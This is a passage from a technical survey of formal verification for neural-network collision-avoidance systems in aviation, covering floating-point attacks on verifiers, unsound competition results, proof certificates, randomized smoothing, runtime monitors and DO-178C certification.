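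### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched deliberately for inputs at which rounding makes a proof fail. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, and used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. The attack has three steps:

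1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust. Reducing the brightness factor by a further ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Find the image within the permitted radius where the correct answer leads by the smallest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels and keep those that reduce the lead, until the program gives a wrong answer.

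Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset and on five implementations of the same network, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, and in all 82 MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed. The attack worked most often, in 32 of 64 cases, on an implementation that used a fast method of calculation called Winograd convolution.

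Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose for such close cases. Loose bounds leave some margin for rounding error, but they don't guarantee safety. When Jia and Rinard chose the weights themselves, they could build a network that fools CROWN too. The network exploits a difference in rounding. Verifiers often merge layers whose units are always on into a single multiplication, while the running program computes the layers one by one and rounds differently. The network compares a score that should always be zero with a constant of 0.0000001, and rounding pushes the score above the constant. A dishonest supplier could use this trick to get an unsafe network accepted.

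Failures caused by rounding would be rare in flight, because nobody chooses encounters to trigger them, but a proof is supposed to cover every input.

### Closing the gap from rounding

Jia and Rinard point out that proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, to allow for rounding errors, guarantees nothing unless someone has also shown that the errors are smaller than this margin. If the error in every score is proved to be at most E, the program chooses the same advisory as the exact network whenever that advisory beats the others by more than 2E in the exact network. The limit has to hold for the particular program and processor, so an engineer who switches to a faster method of calculation has to derive it again.

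Some verifiers allow for rounding. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. However, *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that verifiers described as sound put bounds on the exact network, and argues that this is the wrong target because nobody deploys the exact network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies the problem for proofs based on a limit to how fast a network's output can change.

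Another option is to design the network so that rounding errors cannot change its output. Suppose every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the program's error is never more than 0.001. Rounding each result to the nearest 0.01 then recovers the exact value. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values in this way, though such networks are less well studied.

Collision avoidance allows a third method because it has so few inputs. In the study by Bak and Tran, the system rounds its inputs to a grid, and the proof comes from running the network at grid points instead of analysing its weights. If an engineer ran the network on the flight computer, the outputs would include that computer's rounding errors. The proof would then cover the real program, as long as the program always gives the same output for the same input.

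### Checking the code itself

Engineers already have tools that check ordinary programs in languages such as C. These tools model rounding exactly, so in principle they could verify the network as it will run. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 short C programs whose correct answers are already known. The programs range from single functions such as SoftSign to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

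On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong one for 3 per cent, and none for the rest. About one in five of their answers was therefore wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time. One suspected cause was functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose exact behaviour the C standard does not specify. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but this made little difference.

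The tools ran with their settings from the 2024 software verification competition. The competition has included NeuroCodeBench 2.0 since its 2026 edition, which gives developers a reason to improve their tools. For now, engineers must choose between tools that can handle a whole ACAS Xu network but don't model the program's rounding, and tools that model the rounding but rarely finish.

The network's file format is another source of uncertainty. Verifiers read networks in the ONNX format, which has no exact mathematical definition. Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence: it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Two programs can therefore follow the documentation and still compute different results. A working group is preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

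### Wrong answers from verifiers

In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen verifiers had at least one result that the organisers marked as incorrect.

| Tool | Incorrect | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 sets |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three other sets 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | distorted digits 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
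| SobolBox | 2 | generated images of vehicles |
| CORA | 1 | logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Besides false proofs, Ladner and colleagues' count includes cases in which a tool correctly reported that a property fails but supplied no valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out.

NeuralSAT's 86 incorrect results on safeNLP, the sentence-sorting tests, are harder to interpret. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the 418 true properties in this set, so at most 28 of the 86 can concern true properties and at least 58 must concern false ones. The published totals do not show whether NeuralSAT reported those false properties as proved, which could put an unsafe network into service, or refuted them with invalid counterexamples, which could not.

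Competition organisers can detect false proofs reliably only if they know the right answers, as they do for the logic puzzles. The puzzles' designer generated 100 formulas of the 3-SAT type, half with a solution and half without, and turned each into a network, much as Sälzer and Lange did in their proof.

Verifiers usually try a quick attack on the network first and start a proof only if the attack fails, so an ordinary false property seldom tests the part of the program that produces proofs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes how to train a network that gives wrong answers at a few chosen inputs and correct, stable answers almost everywhere else. Attacks tend to miss these planted counterexamples, so the verifier has to try to prove a false property. With 206 planted counterexamples, the method exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

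The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench for the competition. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, every property in the set had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably came from a bug. The 2026 set also seems to include true properties, since five tools each proved 14 of the 60 and received no penalty for them. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, more than any other tool, but received its only penalty of the year on this set.

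### How a false proof can go unnoticed

Outside such special sets, a false proof costs a tool points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

The results of SobolBox show how readily this rule counts unproved properties as proved. SobolBox runs the network on many sample inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. Yet in the main track the organisers credited it with 204 proofs, 115 of them on ACAS Xu, and penalised it only twice. Most of the 204 properties are probably true, but SobolBox did not prove any of them. On the generated images of vehicles, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than α,β-CROWN.

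ACT's 200 reported proofs on the vision transformers, against 123 for α,β-CROWN, are suspicious for a similar reason. The designers had removed the images on which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. ACT's record on the distorted digits, where 64 properties are true and 8 are false, is a better test. ACT was right about all the true ones but only one of the false ones, and the organisers marked its other seven results as incorrect. A tool that reported a proof whenever its attack failed could produce this pattern, and it would also get 200 out of 200 on the transformers.

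However, ACT does not report everything as proved. On CIFAR-100 it reported only 35 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 127. It also compares its bounds with sample runs of the network to detect mistakes. All 200 transformer properties may be true, but the results don't show whether ACT had valid proofs of them.

In another set, two tools gave opposite answers to at least one question and neither lost points. The set has 50 questions about nonlinear properties of a cruise-control network. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, at least one property was both proved and refuted.

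Under a rule introduced in 2026, the organisers run the network on each submitted counterexample in a fixed software environment. The input must lie within the permitted limits, with no tolerance. If the output also breaks the property with no tolerance, the counterexample is valid and the organisers penalise any tool that reported a proof. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised.

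Suppose the property is f < 0.50005, where f is the network from the earlier examples and has a true maximum of 0.5. A verifier can prove this property. Another tool submits x = 0.5 as a counterexample. There f is 0.5, which is 0.00005 too low to break the property but within the tolerance, so both tools earn 10 points. In earlier years, the organisers applied the tolerance to the limits in the property itself, which could turn a true property into a false one.

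Nobody lost points in the cruise-control set, so any counterexample to a property that α,β-CROWN had proved must have been valid only within the tolerance. It is still unclear which answer is right. α,β-CROWN also rounds its calculations, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases can depend on the software that runs the network. For a real system, the practical solution is to specify a margin much larger than 0.0001, so that the dispute doesn't affect safety.

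### A verifier written by an AI

Vibecheck came second in the main track with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes from plain-language instructions. α,β-CROWN builds on years of published research by several groups, and Vibecheck uses many of the same methods, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

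Vibecheck reported 1,947 proofs in the main track, and the organisers recorded no incorrect result for it, which is evidence of its quality. It also came first on SoundnessBench, with 14 proofs and 39 counterexamples, and left the other seven properties unresolved instead of reporting false proofs.

But the record is weaker evidence for Vibecheck's proofs than one might expect from the number 1,947. Most of the false properties in the competition are easy to refute, so they test Vibecheck's search for counterexamples more than its proofs. Many of the sets also date from earlier years, so developers can correct mistakes on them before the competition. A bug that appears only with an unusual type of layer, or with very large weights, could have escaped all these tests. SobolBox received only two penalties even though its method proves nothing, so a clean record alone cannot establish soundness.

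The same doubts apply to verifiers that people wrote, and the bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT justify those doubts. Reading the code is not a practical solution. Desmartin and colleagues, whose work on Marabou is described in the next part, cite the view that verifying a mature verifier would be close to infeasible. If each proof came with evidence that a simple program could check, it would matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

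### Proofs that a small program can check

A counterexample is already evidence of this kind, since anyone can run the network on it. Evidence that no counterexample exists is harder to provide, but the Farkas lemma supplies it for a single linear case. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply each by a suitable nonnegative number and add the results to get an impossible statement, such as −0.1 ≥ 0. Equations can have multipliers of either sign.

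The network f = A − 2B, with A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, x − 0.5), is again a small example. To prove that f stays below 0.6, a verifier must show that no x gives f ≥ 0.6. It splits the problem into cases by the sign of x.

If x ≥ 0, then A = x. A counterexample would have to satisfy

x − 2B − 0.6 ≥ 0, B ≥ 0 and B − x + 0.5 ≥ 0.

The last two inequalities hold because the output of a ReLU is never below zero or below its input. Adding all three, each with a multiplier of 1, cancels x and B and leaves −0.1 ≥ 0, which is impossible.

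If x ≤ 0, then A = 0. A counterexample would have to satisfy

−2B − 0.6 ≥ 0 and B ≥ 0.

Adding the first to twice the second leaves −0.6 ≥ 0, so the multipliers are 1 and 2.

The certificate consists of the split and these five multipliers. Finding them may take a long search, but a checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every x and that the sums are right. The checker needs no simplex algorithm or rules for choosing splits.

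Marabou can produce certificates of this form, as a tree of splits with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. Its original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could contain errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a new checker written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and Desmartin and colleagues proved that if it accepts a certificate, the inequalities and ReLU constraints have no common solution.

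Desmartin and colleagues tested their Imandra checker on 456 certificates for two small networks. One has 137 ReLU units and predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and the other has 32 units and steers a robot. The checker accepted every certificate. Marabou took between five and six seconds on average to find a proof, the C++ checker took at most 0.03 seconds to check it, and the Imandra checker took about 25 seconds. They attribute the difference between the checkers partly to exact arithmetic and partly to simple data structures that they could replace with faster ones.

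Larger networks would need much larger certificates. The Reluplex proof of ACAS Xu property 5 used 58,914 splits. A certificate for that many splits, with one multiplier for each of the roughly 600 equations in every final case, could contain about 36 million numbers and take up nearly 300 megabytes. Desmartin and colleagues tested only certificates below 5 megabytes and switched off some of Marabou's shortcuts because the checker could not yet handle them. A modern verifier would probably need fewer splits for property 5, but a proof for a large image network can involve hundreds of thousands of cases.

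The developers of NeuralSAT have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues cite it and say that a long-term goal for the competition is to require a proof for every property a tool reports as true. Such a rule would have settled the question of ACT's 200 transformers and prevented SobolBox from claiming any proofs.

Even a perfect checker would not solve the first problem of this section. The certificate shows that the exact network has the property, so rounding errors in the verifier no longer matter, but rounding errors on the aircraft still do. Engineers would also have to show that the flight software stays close enough to the exact network.

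### Connecting the network to the whole system

The proof about the network is also only one part of the argument that aircraft stay apart. In the control-envelope method, for example, different tools produce the proof about flight and the proof about the network, and someone has to make sure the two combine into a valid argument.

The proof about flight uses feet, seconds and advisories, while the network receives rescaled numbers and returns a list of scores. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. If an engineer converts a limit wrongly, the proof about flight and the proof about the network can both be correct and the aircraft can still be unsafe.

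Vehicle is a programming language designed to reduce this risk. An engineer writes the network's property once, in notation close to ordinary mathematics, and can include the conversion from feet to network inputs. Vehicle translates the property into questions for a verifier. It can also export the property to Agda, the proof assistant in which Roy and colleagues wrote out the meaning of VNN-LIB. The engineer can then use the property as an established fact in an Agda proof about the whole system. Vehicle also checks that lists have the right length, so a property with four inputs for a five-input network causes an error before verification starts. A related language, CAISAR, works with more verifiers but is less expressive in how it describes data.

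A system proof built this way still depends on the verifier's answer being correct. Desmartin and colleagues expect checked certificates to let proof assistants use results about neural networks without trusting the verifier. Vehicle's specifications also use exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, so the Agda proof, too, describes the network computed in exact arithmetic rather than the program on board.

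## Probabilistic guarantees and runtime monitors

For many networks, a proof is not feasible because the network is too large, nobody can state the property exactly, or the property is false. Engineers can then look for a guarantee that holds with high probability, or place a small program that has been proved correct between the network and the controls.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with a majority vote. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every value in each copy, runs the network on all of them and takes the most frequent answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network gives its most frequent answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to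 the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the majority answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 · 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof uses the least robust network that fits these probabilities. With two possible answers, that network separates the images with a flat boundary. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies fall on one side, the original image is 1.28σ from the boundary, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. Shifting the image that far towards the boundary leaves half the copies on each side, so any shorter shift keeps most of them on the original side.

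R measures the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The radii in the verification competition limit the change to each value separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 can turn one value from black to white or shift 1,000 values by 8/255 each. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so covering every change of up to 2/255 per value requires an R of about 3.

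The theorem applies to networks of any size because it does not depend on their structure. Most of the computation goes into estimating p_A. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most frequent answer and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the bound on p_A stays below 1, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

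Later work improved the accuracy by making the network handle noise better. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to treat clean and noisy versions of an image alike. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) removes the noise with an image-generating model of 552 million parameters, then classifies the result with a network of 87 million parameters. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

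| Study | R = 0.5 | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Lei and colleagues | 64% | 51% | 33% | not reported |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The 64 per cent in the last row comes from only 100 images, so sampling error alone could move it by about nine points either way. Lei and colleagues tested 500 images, and their largest model took 1 minute 41 seconds per image. A smaller model with 10,000 noisy copies took 6 seconds per image and reached 45 per cent at R = 1. An earlier method that also removes noise with an image-generating model took 52 minutes per image.

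A deterministic alternative now also works at this scale. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks of one and two billion parameters from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs. If such a network has a single output of 0.8 and decides by its sign, no change to the input smaller than 0.8 can reverse the decision. One run therefore gives both the decision and its certificate, without sampling. The larger network has a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent on ImageNet at R = 1, about a third of the best smoothing result.

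The small chance of a false certificate is not the main weakness of smoothing, because the program generates the noise itself and can draw as many samples as it needs. With 100,000 noisy copies, reducing the allowed chance from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the largest possible R only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

A bigger drawback for an aircraft is that the certificate applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network. Cohen and colleagues could poll 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no answer on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1 per cent. Like every local robustness result, the certificate covers only small changes to one image.

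### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate a limit that the next error will stay within, with a given probability. Suppose an engineer runs a landing network on 999 images with known positions, sorts the errors by size and finds that the 990th smallest is 4 metres. If the next image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is at most 4 metres is at least 99 per cent. The engineer doesn't need to know how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

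Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, use this method to make smoothing faster. They train a second network to predict p_A from the clean image, then use conformal prediction to find a margin that covers its overestimates with high probability. If the second network predicts 0.93 and the margin is 0.03, the program uses 0.90 and gets R = 0.64 for σ = 0.5, as before. One run of the second network replaces up to 10,000 runs of the first, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing in their tests. After about 100,000 images, the computation saved exceeds the computation used in preparation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) avoids most of the sampling by approximating how noise passes through the network, and reports speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices.

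Verification tools can use conformal prediction instead of calculating a reachable set exactly. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes a basic version by Hashemi and colleagues. The tool runs the network on one set of random inputs to roughly estimate the outputs, then uses a second set to decide how large a box must be to contain a new output with the required probability. The method only requires running the network, so it works for networks that no verifier can analyse. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) lists further uses in planning, control and checks during operation.

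Such a box can leave out the inputs that matter. The three-unit network g from the discussion of testing is zero everywhere between 0 and 1 except for a spike between 0.40 and 0.42. About 2 per cent of random inputs fall in the spike, so a 95 per cent conformal limit on the output would almost certainly be zero. That limit is correct, but it does not hold for an encounter that falls in the spike. The 99 per cent for the landing network is also an average over all images. The error could exceed 4 metres on every image taken at dusk if those make up less than 1 per cent of the total. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the limit vary with the state of the system, which can help if the errors depend on that state.

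Proofs can also be used to bound the probability of failure. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into regions and looks for those in which the output is always safe or always unsafe. For g, proving that the output is zero from 0 to 0.40 and from 0.42 to 1 shows that a random input is safe with a probability of at least 98 per cent. This approach can establish very small failure probabilities without the huge number of trials that sampling would need. But it requires the exact distribution of inputs, which is uncertain for rare encounters.

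### Why sampling cannot reach one in a billion

A system that fails each test with probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such tests without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a thousand tests, that limit is about 3 in 1,000.

For failures that could destroy an aircraft, the usual certification target is at most one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for over 340 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network restarts the count, because the earlier hours were flown with a different network.

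Conformal prediction has the same limit. With 999 past errors, the strongest guarantee it provides is that the next error will exceed the largest of them with probability at most one in 1,000. A bound of one in a billion requires almost a billion examples.

A simulator can produce trials much faster, but the 3/n rule then applies to the simulator's model of traffic. The trials must have the same conditions as real use, including the mix of weather, pilots and aircraft. Even within the model, rare faults are easy to miss. The lowest collision rate that Bak and Tran measured for the ACAS Xu networks was one in about 21 million encounters. At that rate, ten million simulations would show no collision about 60 per cent of the time.

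### A proved program beside an unproved one

The Simplex arrangement has three parts: an unproved controller that normally flies the aircraft, a proved monitor that checks each of its actions before it takes effect, and a proved fallback controller that takes over when the monitor rejects an action. The network can be the unproved controller, so the arrangement does not require it to be safe. (Simplex here is unrelated to the simplex method that Reluplex uses.) Researchers who study systems that learn by trial and error often call the monitor and fallback together a shield.

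A control envelope gives the monitor a rule for accepting or rejecting an action. In the cruise-control example, d is the gap, w is the closing speed, B is the strongest braking, and decisions are at most T seconds apart. Teuber and colleagues write the envelope as a short program with three options: brake fully, hold the speed if one condition is true, or choose any acceleration between −B and a maximum A if another condition is true.

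ModelPlex converts this program into a formula about a single decision. It gives the chosen acceleration a name of its own, a⁺, turns each test in the program into a condition on a⁺ and the current state, and joins the three options with "or". Apart from an extra condition for cars that touch and separate between decisions, the result is

a⁺ = −B, or

a⁺ = 0 and w² ≤ 2B·(d − wT), or

−B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A and (w + a⁺T)² ≤ 2B·(d − wT − a⁺T²/2).

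The monitor substitutes the current values and checks whether any of the three lines is true. Suppose B = 8 metres per second squared, T = 0.1 seconds, the closing speed is 20 metres per second, and the network chooses an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. At a gap of 28 metres, the last line becomes 408 ≤ 416, which is true, so the monitor allows the action. At 26 metres it becomes 408 ≤ 384, which is false, so the car brakes fully instead, with 1 metre to spare.

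VerSAILLE checks the same formula for every state in the invariant before the car is used, whereas a runtime monitor checks it only for the car's current state. The monitor therefore needs no neural network verifier and works with a network of any size or type. For aircraft, the monitor could use the safe regions from the ACAS X proof. If the network's advisory is outside its region and another advisory is inside its own, the monitor issues the other one. In the states covered by those regions, this monitor would have blocked the unsafe advisories that Teuber and colleagues found in six of eight VerticalCAS networks.

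### Keeping part of the table as a safety net

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a related design for ACAS Xu, in which neural networks replace most of the original table. The aircraft keeps the table entries, called the safety net, for regions where a verifier could not show that the network agrees with the table.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. The engineers divide the possible encounters into boxes along the grid lines of the table. For each box, a verifier works out which advisories the network could give and compares them with the table's. DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, runs first, and the slower tools Reluplex and Planet then check the boxes it leaves undecided. In flight, a small program checks whether the current encounter lies in a stored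 box. If so, the table gives the advisory, and otherwise the network does.

Damour and colleagues tested this on a reduced problem with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second and no time left before the loss of vertical separation, which gave 304,000 boxes. According to Christensen and colleagues, the two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases. The safety nets took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, compared with 122 and 218 megabytes for the networks.

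Christensen and colleagues used a simpler method to build open-source safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran each network at every grid point of the table and stored the points where it was wrong. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units and were correct on at least 97 per cent of the data. The network and safety net together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for HorizontalCAS and more than ten times smaller for VerticalCAS. A less accurate network needs a larger safety net, but the combined system is still correct at every grid point. This guarantee holds only at the grid points, whereas the box method also covers the space between them. Rounding the aircraft's inputs to the grid, as in Bak and Tran's proof, would remove this difference.

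Both versions guarantee only that the hybrid system agrees with the table, not that it prevents collisions. If the table gives a bad advisory, the hybrid system gives it too. The method also needs a complete table of correct answers, which does not exist for a network that reads camera images. In slides from 2022, Claire Pagetti, who works on certifying machine learning for aviation, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because its table provides a "golden truth" to compare with.

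Where a lookup table exists, the network may not be necessary. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compress the ACAS Xu tables without changing any advisory. A binary decision diagram is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input in which identical parts of the table share the same questions. Boniol and colleagues report that the compressed tables use much less memory, respond in a predictable time and run on small onboard computers. The original reason for using networks in ACAS Xu was to save storage, so exact compression removes much of the case for them there. It does not help with tasks that have no table.

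### Where a monitor can fail

A monitor checks actions against the state it receives, so it needs accurate sensors. In the cruise-control example, suppose the true gap is 26 metres but the sensor reports 28. The monitor allows an acceleration of 3.8 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later it triggers full braking, but by then the car needs about 26 metres to match the speed of the car in front and has only 24. The car hits the one in front at a relative speed of about 5.6 metres per second, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as proved.

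If the sensor's error never exceeds 2 metres, the monitor can allow for it by subtracting 2 metres from every reading. But if another neural network estimates the gap from camera images, the limit on the error usually comes from test images. Conformal prediction might show that 99 per cent of errors are below 2 metres, in which case the error could be larger than the monitor allows for up to 1 per cent of the time. The safety of the whole system again depends on statistics, even though the monitor itself is proved correct.

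The monitor also needs a safe fallback at every moment. A car can almost always brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the monitor must step in while the fallback still works, even if the danger is not yet visible. In the earlier example of two level aircraft at the same altitude, the climb has to begin at least 5.6 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. A monitor that runs once a second has to order the climb when between 5.6 and 6.6 seconds remain, because the next check would come too late. A monitor cannot help if no advisory is safe, for example because a second aircraft blocks the climb.

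Frequent switching can itself be harmful. Suppose the network advises a descent, the monitor replaces it with a climb, and a second later the network's descent is acceptable again. A pilot who needs three seconds to react will be following an instruction that has already changed. To reduce switching, a monitor can keep the fallback in control until the danger has passed, using a rule like the one that blocks a second reversal in VerticalCAS. However, the aircraft then spends more time under the cautious fallback.

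The envelope proof covers switching within its model because it allows any sequence of permitted actions. The harm comes from what the model leaves out, such as a pilot's delay or loss of trust in a system that keeps changing its advice. Engineers can add the delay to the model and prove the envelope again, but the envelope will be smaller.

### What the engineer still has to prove

The main argument for monitors is that engineers have to prove a small, conventional program correct instead of the network. The cruise-control monitor evaluates only a few inequalities, so an engineer can read it, test it, bound its rounding errors and prove it correct with established methods. The network can change without affecting the proof, and nobody has to understand its weights.

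This argument is strong where engineers already have an envelope, reliable sensors and a fallback, as in cruise control and much of collision avoidance between two aircraft. Elsewhere they still have to find them, and the monitor's small size does not make that easier.

Testing is much more useful once a monitor is in place, because it then only has to establish how often the monitor overrides the network. The override rate affects comfort and efficiency more than safety. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent trials without an override show with 95 per cent confidence that overrides occur in fewer than one case in 1,000.

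The network's failure rate can be multiplied by the monitor's miss rate only if the miss rate holds for the failures that occur in flight. If the network fails less than once in 100,000 hours and the monitor misses fewer than one in 10,000 of those failures, the monitor misses a network failure less than once in a billion hours. Engineers could establish the first figure with 300,000 hours of testing and the second with 30,000 representative network failures created in a simulator. But if the network fails in flight because a sensor reports the wrong distance, and the monitor uses the same sensor, the monitor will probably miss the failure.

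## What aviation regulators require

Regulators have never required a proof that aircraft cannot collide, from TCAS or from any other system. They ask how bad the consequences of a failure could be, and they demand more evidence where the consequences are worse. For large aeroplanes, the scale looks like this:

| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Software level | Code that tests must exercise |
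|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (usually loss of the aircraft) | below 1 in a billion | A | every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| Hazardous (a few deaths or serious injuries) | below 1 in 10 million | B | both outcomes of every decision |
| Major (much less safety margin, possible injuries) | below 1 in 100,000 | C | every statement |
| Minor (slightly more work for the crew) | below 1 in 1,000 | D | no set amount |

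The targets apply to failures of the aircraft's systems. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for a pump or a circuit board because such parts break down at random. A program with a mistake in it goes wrong every time the conditions for the mistake arise, so engineers give software a level instead of a failure rate. The standard DO-178C lists the objectives developers must meet at each level, with 71 at level A and 26 at level D.

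Many of these objectives concern the path from requirements to code. Engineers write requirements for the program, refine them until they are detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. At levels A to C, every line has to trace back to a requirement. TCAS, for example, allows the pilot five seconds to react. A reviewer can go from that requirement to the line that sets the delay to 5, or from the line back to the requirement. Engineers also write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests ran. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

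### Proof in place of tests

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets engineers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. Proof is optional at every level, including level A. If engineers use it, the notation must have an exact meaning, the method must be sound, and they must justify every assumption. They still have to run some tests on the flight computer, because a proof about source code does not cover the hardware.

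Engineers who use proof instead of tests cannot measure test coverage (which code the tests exercise), so DO-333 requires other evidence, including evidence that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify an output for every possible input.

The verifier also needs approval if engineers rely on its answers without checking them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly says that an AI-based tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This is a practical reason to use proof certificates like Marabou's, because only the small program that checks them would need approval.

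### Where a trained network does not fit

The code that runs a neural network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies max(0, x), and each line can easily be traced to a requirement to do exactly that. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, so the same loop can run a good network or a dangerous one.

A neural network's weights come from training data. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe how this affects the usual certification process. Engineers don't write down the intended behaviour in full, since much of it is implicit in the training examples, and they can't trace individual weights to requirements. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and the only explanation for why one of them is 0.03 and not 0.04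 is that training ended there.

ACAS Xu has an advantage over most networks on the first point, because its table specifies the right advisory at every grid point, but it has no advantage on the second.

Measuring which code the tests exercised also stops being useful. The three-unit network g from the discussion of testing is zero between 0 and 1 except for a spike between 0.40 and 0.42. All three of its units are off at x = 0 and on at x = 1. Tests at these two points exercise both outcomes of every decision in the code, which satisfies even the level A rule, but they miss the spike because g is zero at both. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that if the program computes max(0, x) without a branch, one test is enough to satisfy the rule.

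Engineers train a network on powerful machines, and moving it to a small flight computer, often in another programming language, can change its outputs slightly.

A formal proof covers the spike that the two tests miss, and it can show that the network meets a human-written requirement, but it does not make the weights traceable. It meets the completeness condition of DO-333 only if the properties cover the whole input range. The ten ACAS Xu properties cover far less than that. The VerticalCAS property of Julian and colleagues comes much closer to covering it, because it applies wherever the choice of advisory decides whether an escape remains.

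### New documents, mostly drafts

In 2021 the standards body SAE International published SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why engineers cannot rely on the existing standards for AI. Its replacement is still unfinished. The main documents stand as follows in early December 2026:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
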